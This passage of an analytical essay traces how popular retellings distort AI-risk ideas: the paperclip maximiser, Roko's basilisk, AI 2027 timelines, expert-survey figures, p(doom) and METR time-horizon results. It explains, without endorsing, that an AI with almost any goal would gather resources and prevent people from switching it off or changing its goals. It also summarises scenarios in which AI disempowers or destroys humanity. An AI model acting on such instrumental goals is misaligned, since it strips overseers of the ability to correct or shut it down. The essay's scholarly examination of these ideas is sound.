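Drexler also argued that researchers in unrelated fields adopted the word "nanotechnology", tried to distance themselves from grey goo, and ended up falsely denying that his machines were possible. In his view, the resulting "denial and polarisation" held back both research and discussion.

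Bennett and Sarewitz's account supports the part about denial. They write that supporters of the national initiative tried to discredit Joy from the outset, either by declaring self-replicating nanobots impossible or by saying that nobody could stop the research anyway. They suspect that scientists called runaway replication impossible because, if it were possible, it might be sensible to abandon some research, and scientists found that unthinkable. They admit that this is speculation, and even if true, it would not show that Smalley was wrong about the chemistry.

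A change to a US nanotechnology funding bill in 2003 is more concrete evidence. According to a 2004 commentary in The New Atlantis that strongly favours Drexler, the bill originally called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was feasible. The version that became law called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which scientists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted that the alliance had asked a senator's staff to remove the original study. The alliance's president described the Drexler supporters who complained as "denizens of their mom's basements".

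The historian Patrick McCray agrees that Drexler lost influence. UC Santa Barbara quotes him as saying that the national initiative was not Drexler's version of nanotechnology and that "for years, he was marginalized". His explanation there concerns competing visions of the field and does not involve fear of grey goo.

There are other reasons to doubt that grey goo was the main cause. Toumey (2005) notes in *Narratives for Nanotech* that Scientific American had portrayed Drexler and his followers as comic eccentrics in 1996, four years before Joy's essay. Enthusiasts for Drexler's ideas also hoped to live indefinitely and upload minds into machines, which gave cautious scientists ample reason to keep their distance. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, blames much of the confusion on scientists and engineers who used one word for two fields. That problem, which "singularity"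 also had, would have existed without grey goo.

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, attribute much of the polarisation to publications such as Chemical & Engineering News, which sit between research journals and the general press. They argue that people at these publications recruited Drexler and Smalley to help turn a complex set of uncertainties into two opposed views, and that this attracted readers and influenced policy.

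Toumey, an anthropologist, thinks extravagant promises provoked extravagant fears, and that shrill warnings from campaigners such as the ETC Group, which called for a moratorium, then helped to erase the positions in between. But he also oversimplifies Drexler's position. He places Drexler, who wrote the most famous warning about nanotechnology, among those who embraced it uncritically, and describes *Engines of Creation* as a book that popularised its "vivid and exciting possibilities".

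Nanotechnology research in the broad sense did very well. Bennett and Sarewitz report that funding for the national initiative rose from $270 million at its launch to $961 million in 2004. But Drexler's programme got no comparable support, and discussion of it suffered too, because scientists' criticism kept the Drexler and Joy scenario out of most mainstream accounts of nanotechnology's social effects.

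There is little sign that grey goo frightened the general public. *Public Perception*, a chapter on attitudes to nanotechnology, argues that the apocalyptic scenarios were probably "simply a sideshow". In a survey reported by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, although more than 90% had an opinion on whether its benefits would outweigh its risks. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) reports that people who said they knew about the subject were substantially more likely to expect net benefits, though they may have been enthusiasts from the start.

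Drexler was therefore right that many scientists dismissed his proposal and that the debate became polarised, but he probably blamed grey goo too much. The panic seems to have affected the public less than it affected the scientists, officials and companies who worried about public fear.

### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into paperclips or paperclip factories, killing everyone without malice. In the popular version, somebody puts an AI in charge of a factory and tells it to make paperclips, and it obeys far too literally.

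The paperclip example dates from about the time Yudkowsky changed his mind on whether intelligence brings morality. According to a LessWrong contributor, it probably first appeared in his message to the Extropians' mailing list. In it, he imagined hostile AIs with no admirable quality except "pure computational intelligence", which they devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. He added that this seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our full set of moral instincts. The message was about intelligence without good values and did not explain how an AI would come to want paperclips.

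In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom suggested that well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing an AI's goals, and that the AI might then transform "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. In this version nobody wants the AI to maximise paperclips, and it isn't obeying an order.

The popular story also comes from Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that manages production in a factory and whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A journalist who tells the factory story may therefore be faithfully repeating one of its originators.

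Yudkowsky rejects that version. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the alignment research site Alignment Forum, reports that he has since said he meant a case where people give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that seems completely arbitrary to us, such as filling the universe with tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure, as distinct from an outer alignment failure, in which people give the AI the wrong goal.

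| Version | Where the goal comes from | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians | Not stated | High intelligence can serve a worthless goal |
| Bostrom, 2003 | A design mistake by well-meaning programmers | One error in an AI's goals could be catastrophic |
| Bostrom, 2014, and the popular story | People give it the goal | A harmless-sounding goal becomes deadly without limits |
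| Yudkowsky's later account | It arises inside the AI, unintended | Choosing a good goal does not ensure that the AI adopts it |

The difference matters because each version suggests a different remedy. Better orders might be enough if the danger is an AI that takes orders too literally, but even perfect orders will not make an AI safe if it can end up with a goal that nobody gave it. Critics often object that a superintelligent machine would understand that its owner didn't want the planet turned into paperclips. That is a natural reply to the factory story, although an AI could understand this and not care. The objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's later version, in which nobody asked for paperclips.

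An AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal, because doing so would help it succeed. This lesson survives in every version, so someone who knows only the factory story can still learn it.

The wiki's editors eventually renamed the example "squiggle maximizer" to match Yudkowsky's account. Some readers objected. One wrote on LessWrong that the new name might help spread the squiggle idea but that "it's a different idea", and that a term's origin does not determine what it means now. Another agreed that there were two concepts and defended the factory story as good for newcomers, although "nobody believes that this is exactly what will happen". The same reader had seen no argument that squiggles were more likely than paperclips or anything else.

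The entry's text only partly reflects its new name. It starts with squiggles, then describes an AI that improves itself to make more paperclips.

The original meaning is disputed, so it is hard to say exactly what the popular story leaves out. Yudkowsky's later account fits his early message but goes beyond it, and the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment became established only after Hubinger and others introduced them in 2019. The safest summary of his original point, based on what his early message said, is that intelligence does not guarantee good values. Bostrom accepts the factory story as a paraphrase of his own point, but Yudkowsky does not.

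The editors became more careful about attributing the example's intended lesson. The edit history on the Alignment Forum shows that an earlier version described what "the originally intended lesson was", while the current one says that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it. This is the reverse of flattening, because the edit reattached the claim to the person who made it. The editors also changed the credit for the example from Bostrom to conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and then to Yudkowsky alone.

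### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a powerful future AI might have a reason to torture people who had imagined it but had not helped create it. The threat could influence only people who knew about it, so reading the argument would supposedly put the reader in danger. The argument is known as a "basilisk", after the monster that kills with a glance. The term refers to information that harms whoever receives it.

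An AI that does not exist yet can't threaten anyone in the ordinary way. Roko relied on theories of decision-making for agents that can predict each other. Two such agents might cooperate even if they never communicate, because each foresees that the other will cooperate only if it does too. Roko thought a threat could work similarly. People today would foresee the AI's punishment, and the AI would carry it out because it was the kind of agent whose threats people could foresee.

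According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, LessWrong users broadly rejected the idea that a future AI would torture people who hadn't helped build it. Once the AI exists, nothing it does can change whether they helped, so torturing them would waste resources. Some decision theories do recommend following through on such threats, but it isn't clear that anyone can blackmail an agent that uses those theories. The threat would also require a great deal of shared information and trust between the AI and its victims, which they do not seem to have.

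Retellings often reversed Roko's conclusion. Bensinger, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, notes that Roko was arguing against building such an AI. Roko was criticising Yudkowsky's early proposal for an AI that would act on an idealised version of human preferences. When another user said that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks instead of donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

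Turning Roko's argument into a call to help build the AI is a mistake in logic as well as in reporting. His premise was "if we build this AI, it will punish people who did not help", from which someone could conclude either that we should help or that we should never build it. Business Insider drew the moral that people had better help the robots or be killed by them. RationalWiki presented the basilisk as an argument "used" to get people to accept singularitarian ideas or even donate money, but Bensinger says that nobody ever cites an example of someone using it that way.

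Insiders' summaries can also omit the conclusion. The opening of the Alignment Forum's entry describes the threat and the reasons for rejecting it, but does not mention that Roko wanted people to avoid building the AI.

The basilisk became famous more because of Yudkowsky's reaction than because of the argument. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for several years. He later explained on Reddit that he had been shocked that Roko promptly published an idea that Roko himself thought would get people tortured. He said he had not meant that Roko was right, and regretted not making this absolutely clear.

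Outsiders naturally inferred that LessWrong had banned the argument because its users believed it. In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote in Slate that the users were "freaked out by Roko's Basilisk", under a headline calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Bensinger complains that Auerbach glossed over how many users, if any, believed the argument.

Bensinger argues that the ban helped create the myth because it left LessWrong users with little opportunity to explain their views, while people elsewhere pieced the story together from rumours and partial records. He adds that discussions on other sites tended to be about the ban, or older ideas that Roko had cited, rather than Roko's actual claims. Bensinger worked on communications for MIRI and had an obvious interest in defending the community, but he is more credible here because he blames its founder.

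Bensinger's account may still understate how upset people were. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article on the thought experiment as a form of implicit religion, Singler says that it caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. A reader who commented on Bensinger's essay recalled one person being "hideously upset". These reports are compatible with his claim that most commenters rejected the argument, because an idea that most people reject can still distress a few, and some of the uproar may have been about the ban. Neither Slate nor Bensinger says how many people believed the argument.

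The mistake about who believed the argument matters more than any mistake about decision theory, because it is a grave accusation to say that a group used a threat of torture to raise money. The evidence indicates only that one user posted a strange argument on a public site, others told him why it was wrong, and the site's founder handled it badly.

### Why these examples spread

All three examples are short and easy to picture, which probably helped them spread. But vividness can't explain when they spread. Grey goo was just as vivid in 1986 as in 2000, yet press interest in nanotechnology stayed modest until the government started spending heavily on it and a famous technologist warned of its dangers. The basilisk might have remained an old forum post if nobody had banned it. As another commenter on Bensinger's essay noted, successful censorship goes unnoticed, so this case does not show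 that bans usually backfire.

Some equally strange images from the same writers never became as famous. Drexler's passage on the deadly bacteria also describes artificial plants smothering the world in inedible leaves. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that set out to make people smile and filled the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Perhaps these images lacked a good name or the right moment, or perhaps the difference was luck. We study the examples that spread, so we can easily find reasons for their success afterwards.

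Popular retellings of each example leave out something different. Accounts of grey goo tend to omit Drexler's condition about preparation and his later move to factories. The main thing missing from the paperclip story is the reasoning about how the AI gets its goal. Retellings of the basilisk drop its author's conclusion and attribute belief in the basilisk to a whole community.

The originators also made mistakes. Drexler gave his example a memorable name and was slow to replace the picture that went with it. Bostrom published a version of the paperclip story that is easy to read in the way Yudkowsky objects to. Yudkowsky drew attention to the basilisk while trying to suppress it, and didn't explain himself until four years later, on Reddit.

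Their corrections were also harder to spread than the originals. Drexler's desktop factory is easy to picture, but people have no reason to pass it on, and the experiments on dreaded risks suggest that a frightening version spreads more easily. "Squiggle maximizer" is as odd as the name it replaced, but it means nothing to a newcomer until someone explains inner alignment.

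## How forecasts lose their uncertainty

A year is as easy to remember as the paperclip example, and it can likewise displace the forecast it came from. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland, another author, ranks first on the leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, a think tank.

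In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. This sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and the race between the two countries pushes both to neglect safety. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI wipes out humanity around 2030, while the "slowdown" ending is more hopeful.

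Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures". Both are true, because the most likely of many possibilities can still be unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the authors, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". It answers "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected things to move this fast. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and the other authors' medians were later still. The post suggests reading the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the team saw roughly a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast.

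The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives its authors' median dates for AGI. The group counts AI as AGI when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, a stricter definition than most.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
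| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

### Mode and median

The 2027 in the title was Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. In forecasts of new technology, the median is often later than the mode, because an invention can't arrive before today but might take decades longer than expected.

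An invented forecast for AGI shows how far apart they can be:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 10% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| Later | 40% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, provided no later year gets more than 20%. The median is 2029, because the running total passes 50% during that year. It is accurate to report that "she thinks 2027 is the most likely year", but she also thinks there is an 80% chance that the year is not 2027.

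Now suppose a journalist reports the mode one year and the median the next. The forecaster appears to have moved her AGI forecast from 2027 to 2029, although she has not changed her mind. If new evidence then leads her to make every figure a year later, her median becomes 2030. Compared with the old mode, this looks like a three-year delay, but two of those years come from the journalist's switch from mode to median.

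Kokotajlo did change his mind between April 2025 and January 2026. If we read "2028" as the middle of that year, as the project does, his median moved later by about two and a half years. His new median is nearly three and a half years later than his old mode.

### The postponed apocalypse

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, which predicted later dates than the scenario. In January several newspapers reported this as a change in humanity's life expectancy. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised in its headline to reveal "exactly how long is left". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer".

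The least accurate was *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, an article for the business magazine Inc. in which Sheridan (2026) wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI has not passed the human level by then, and humanity goes extinct about three years later in one of two endings. Sheridan presented the prediction as certain, then treated Kokotajlo's uncertainty as a retreat, reporting that he now "doesn't know if and when AI will destroy humanity".

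The text of The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* kept much more of the uncertainty. It explained that 2027 had been the most likely year, mentioned that extinction was only one of the possible outcomes, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that his timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". But the headline misrepresents Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who said that AI could "potentially" be the last technology we build if we don't figure out alignment. It drops that condition and attaches his warning to a "doom timeline", although he told the newspaper that he doesn't agree with the project's timeline.

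The AI Futures Project published three corrections. First, it had never been confident that AGI or any similar milestone would arrive in 2027, although the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied otherwise. Second, several newspapers had compared the old mode with a result the new model produced from median settings. The Washington Post had also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. Third, four of the newspapers had treated the dates displayed on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site used Lifland's settings by default, as noted in a corner of the page.

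The last mistake probably explains why so many readers heard that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to 2034. The Independent gave 2034 as the new model's date for superintelligence, and Sheridan gave it as Kokotajlo's own forecast. His median for AGI was December 2030. The wrong date still appeared after the correction. Nine months later, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, Voss (2026) wrote on a small news site that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Both dates were wrong, and the direction was out of date because his forecasts had by then been getting earlier for months.

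The coverage gave little sense of the longer history. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, judging by a related forecast he made then, and had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022. A shift of two and a half years in the other direction is small compared with that drop of more than four decades.

### Did the authors bring it on themselves?

Some readers complained that "AI 2027" put a year in its title and left its authors' longer timelines in footnotes and supplements. An obvious danger was that if 2027 passed uneventfully, people would treat the whole forecast as refuted, including the parts about the 2030s.

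Specialists misread the scenario too. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a LessWrong post, argued that the team's forecast was far too early, and its writer had imagined himself gloating at Christmas 2027. A reply from the scenario's side said he was basically saying that timelines were longer than 2027, and that "we actually all agree on that". The scenario's title had led him to argue against the wrong date, though he may still have disagreed with the team, since his own median could have been decades later than theirs.

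Kokotajlo and his co-authors say in their defence that they emphasised their uncertainty several times in the original text, and that vague claims about the future are hard to check or dispute. A story has to be set in some year, and Astral Codex Ten said this one stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode and it "would be annoying to change". In November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 was the mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer". In their January corrections, they also conceded that the newspapers' mistake was a "tricky" one because they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently.

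That concession seems right. A journalist had no excuse for writing that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world in April 2027, but taking the title for a central estimate was understandable, since most people would read it that way. A line under the title with each author's median would have been easy to add. The project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, also has a year in its title. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, explain straight away that it is a proposal and "not a prediction".

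### 2027 after all

During 2026 the forecasts moved towards the original date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August that their timelines had shortened slightly again. They had also found alternatives to their forecasting model's main input, METR's time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with 50% success).

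The big change came on 10 November. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

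The forecasters all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their methods gave dates for it from February 2027 to mid-2028. They put the chance of AGI, by their strict definition, at 35–65% before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

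The post's full title is *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. It leaves out the assumption about a slowdown and reduces "likely" to "looks like". "After all" is odder, because it suggests that the authors had confidently predicted 2027, and they had spent much of the year explaining that they never had. They wrote that they wanted to publish quickly because the matter was urgent, which may be why nobody caught the misleading phrase.

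Critics compressed the forecast further. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, quoted the range of 35–65% correctly and then wrote, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." But if the chance that it arrives is 35–65%, the chance that it doesn't is also 35–65%. The range supports "They predict no superintelligence in 2027" equally well, and neither summary is accurate. Tadepalli did print the range first, so his readers can see what he was compressing.

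His objections to the forecast are more substantial and don't depend on that sentence. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, but an AI that excels at research might still lack the data to match experts in other fields. Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also doubts the staff polls in which people reported working up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI researchers were asked a similar question, they said they would give up about 40% of their colleagues.

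Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed less with the forecast and was more exact about how much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He also worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

### An accurate report of a wrong forecast

We should judge reports of *AI 2027* against what the forecasters wrote, and use the events of 2026 only to judge the forecast itself. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives next June, Sheridan will still have misstated what Kokotajlo wrote in 2025. The Independent's sentence about the most likely year will still be correct even if nothing much happens until 2040.

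Checking a forecast is harder, because one outcome rarely refutes a probability. If AGI arrives in 2033, that won't prove the forecaster in the invented example wrong, since she gave the years after 2030 a 40% chance. We can learn more from many small predictions, such as those in *AI 2027*.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025 and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 (21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51). At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Although they were grading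 their own work, they found that the scenario was too fast, as they had said it probably would be.

Most other forecasters instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had done worse than the experts. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. The newspapers that wrote in January that humanity had gained time misreported the forecast, and did so while AI was advancing faster than most forecasters had expected.

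### "Half of AI researchers"

The results of expert surveys also depend on who answered and exactly what they were asked. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. MIT Technology Review published his article on the survey under the headline "No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

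Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years and was terrified of it would have counted towards the 92.5% in Etzioni's favour.

In an October 2026 article, Voss repeats the mistake with a newer survey. To support the supposed delay to 2034, he cites a finding that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That question was about a method, so someone could give the same answer and still expect AGI soon by another route.

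The best-known claim of this kind is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. One question asked how likely it was that human inability to control future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, so half of those who answered that question did give 10% or more.

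Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign about the harms of technology, opened a widely watched 2023 talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*, with this survey result, but mentioned only extinction. When they wrote about the survey in The New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they included disempowerment too. They said that over 700 researchers had been surveyed, but not that most of them were never asked this question. Only 162 people answered it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who checked the claim, noted that "half of AI researchers" came to about 81 people.

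The main weakness of the "half" figure is that 83% of the people contacted never responded, and nobody knows whether those who did were more or less worried than the rest. The small count, 81 of 162, is a lesser problem. If the 162 were a random selection of AI researchers, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, which is good enough for a headline.

The wording matters even more. Other respondents were asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, with no mention of losing control, and their median was 5%. The question about losing control got a higher answer, when it should have got a lower one because it covered only one of the ways AI could destroy us (people could also use it to do so deliberately). Apparently many respondents had no settled figure in mind, and naming a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine. "Half of AI researchers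 put the chance at 5% or less" would have been just as faithful to the survey as the famous version.

AI Impacts repeated the exercise on a larger scale in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15%. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The medians were again 10% for the question about control and 5% for the general one. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so "half" is the top of the range. A writer could instead have quoted the means, which were 14 to 19% because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. All these answers are three years old, and Todd's scoring suggests that the experts were probably expecting slower progress than they got.

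### What a single p(doom) leaves out

People in the field call their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)", a term that began as something of a joke. A single number makes it easy to compare people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several figures together, including 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. But a bare percentage leaves out what counts as doom, when it would happen, and what assumptions the estimate rests on.

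In November 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, a METR researcher whose work with Lifland had helped persuade Kokotajlo to move his median to 2028, published an open letter to his family. He wrote that unless people deliberately and substantially slow frontier AI development, there is about a 50% chance that AI will have destroyed or disempowered humanity by the end of 2030. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) kept the probability and the date but left out the slowdown condition and did not specify the outcome. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, included the slowdown in his full headline, but "survival" suggests that the 50% covers only extinction, when it also includes futures in which humanity survives but is disempowered.

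Omitting the condition can change the number a good deal. A reader who accepts Jurkovic's 50% if there is no serious slowdown, thinks there is a 40% chance of one, and puts the risk at 10% if one happens would have an overall estimate of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%. The condition was also the point of the letter, because people could do something about it.

Comparing forecasts side by side is also misleading when their deadlines differ. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers ten years, a limit that Fortune (2026) included when it reported his forecast, while Jurkovic's 50% runs only to the end of 2030. Jurkovic's figure is about five times as large, but the gap is wider if we spread each risk evenly over its period. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, and 50% by the end of 2030 is about 16% a year, or some 15 times as high. This is partly because Jurkovic also counts disempowerment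 and assumes that there is no slowdown.

Even a forecast that gives a date can be ambiguous about which event it predicts. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by their "timelines", including the first AI with a given ability, the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. These events could be years apart. Someone who expects the point of no return in 2028 and extinction in 2035 could honestly give either year when asked how long we have left.

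A percentage also looks the same whether it comes from a detailed model or from a hunch. Hinton, whose own figure appears in the Axios list, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The AI Impacts surveys partly support his view, since a few words about losing control doubled the median. An expert's guess can still be useful, and a range such as Hinton's shows how precise it is better than a single number does.

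## How test results lose their conditions

A test result usually has better evidence behind it than someone's p(doom), but it applies only to the tasks and conditions of the test. People who repeat the result drop those conditions as easily as they drop the conditions on a forecast. The clearest case is METR's time-horizon chart, which the AI Futures Project used in its forecasts and which METR's own staff have had to explain repeatedly.

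### How METR computes a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave people and AI models the same 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the easiest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. One of the hardest, which takes a person eight hours, is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies. For most tasks, the researchers hired skilled professionals and averaged the times of those who succeeded. They estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times.

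For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. The model therefore has a 50% chance of success on a task with t equal to h, and h is its time horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

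Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. The curve through those two points gives it a 20% chance on a 25-hour task, and it reaches 98% only on tasks of about three minutes. The three-minute figure is only an illustration, because METR has far too few tasks to measure such high reliability.

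OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 model (2025) had one of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months over that period. The researchers trusted this trend more than any single model's figure, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's horizon together.

### What a time horizon does not mean

In January 2026 METR published a note by one of the paper's main authors, who still believed the core results but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't support.

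The hours in a five-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The figure also doesn't cover every kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. According to the January note, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon for software corresponds to three to seven and a half minutes for this kind of computer use.

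The human times also depend on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A job that takes a contractor five hours might therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour.

People also can't safely hand an AI every task shorter than its horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially if mistakes are hard to spot. Trying again may not help either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

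Finally, the estimates are imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time of the note, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, and the note's author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR could have avoided some of the false precision by writing "about five hours", since few people expect an estimate given to the minute to be so uncertain.

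### Where the measure stands in late 2026

The uncertainty grew as models improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the test had few very long tasks and the figures for how long those take humans were often guesses. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

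On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal's headline omits the kind of work and the success rate.

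The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But it also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's summary says that no model cleared the bar on such work, which omits the year's progress. The same article therefore overstates AI's abilities in one place and understates them in another.

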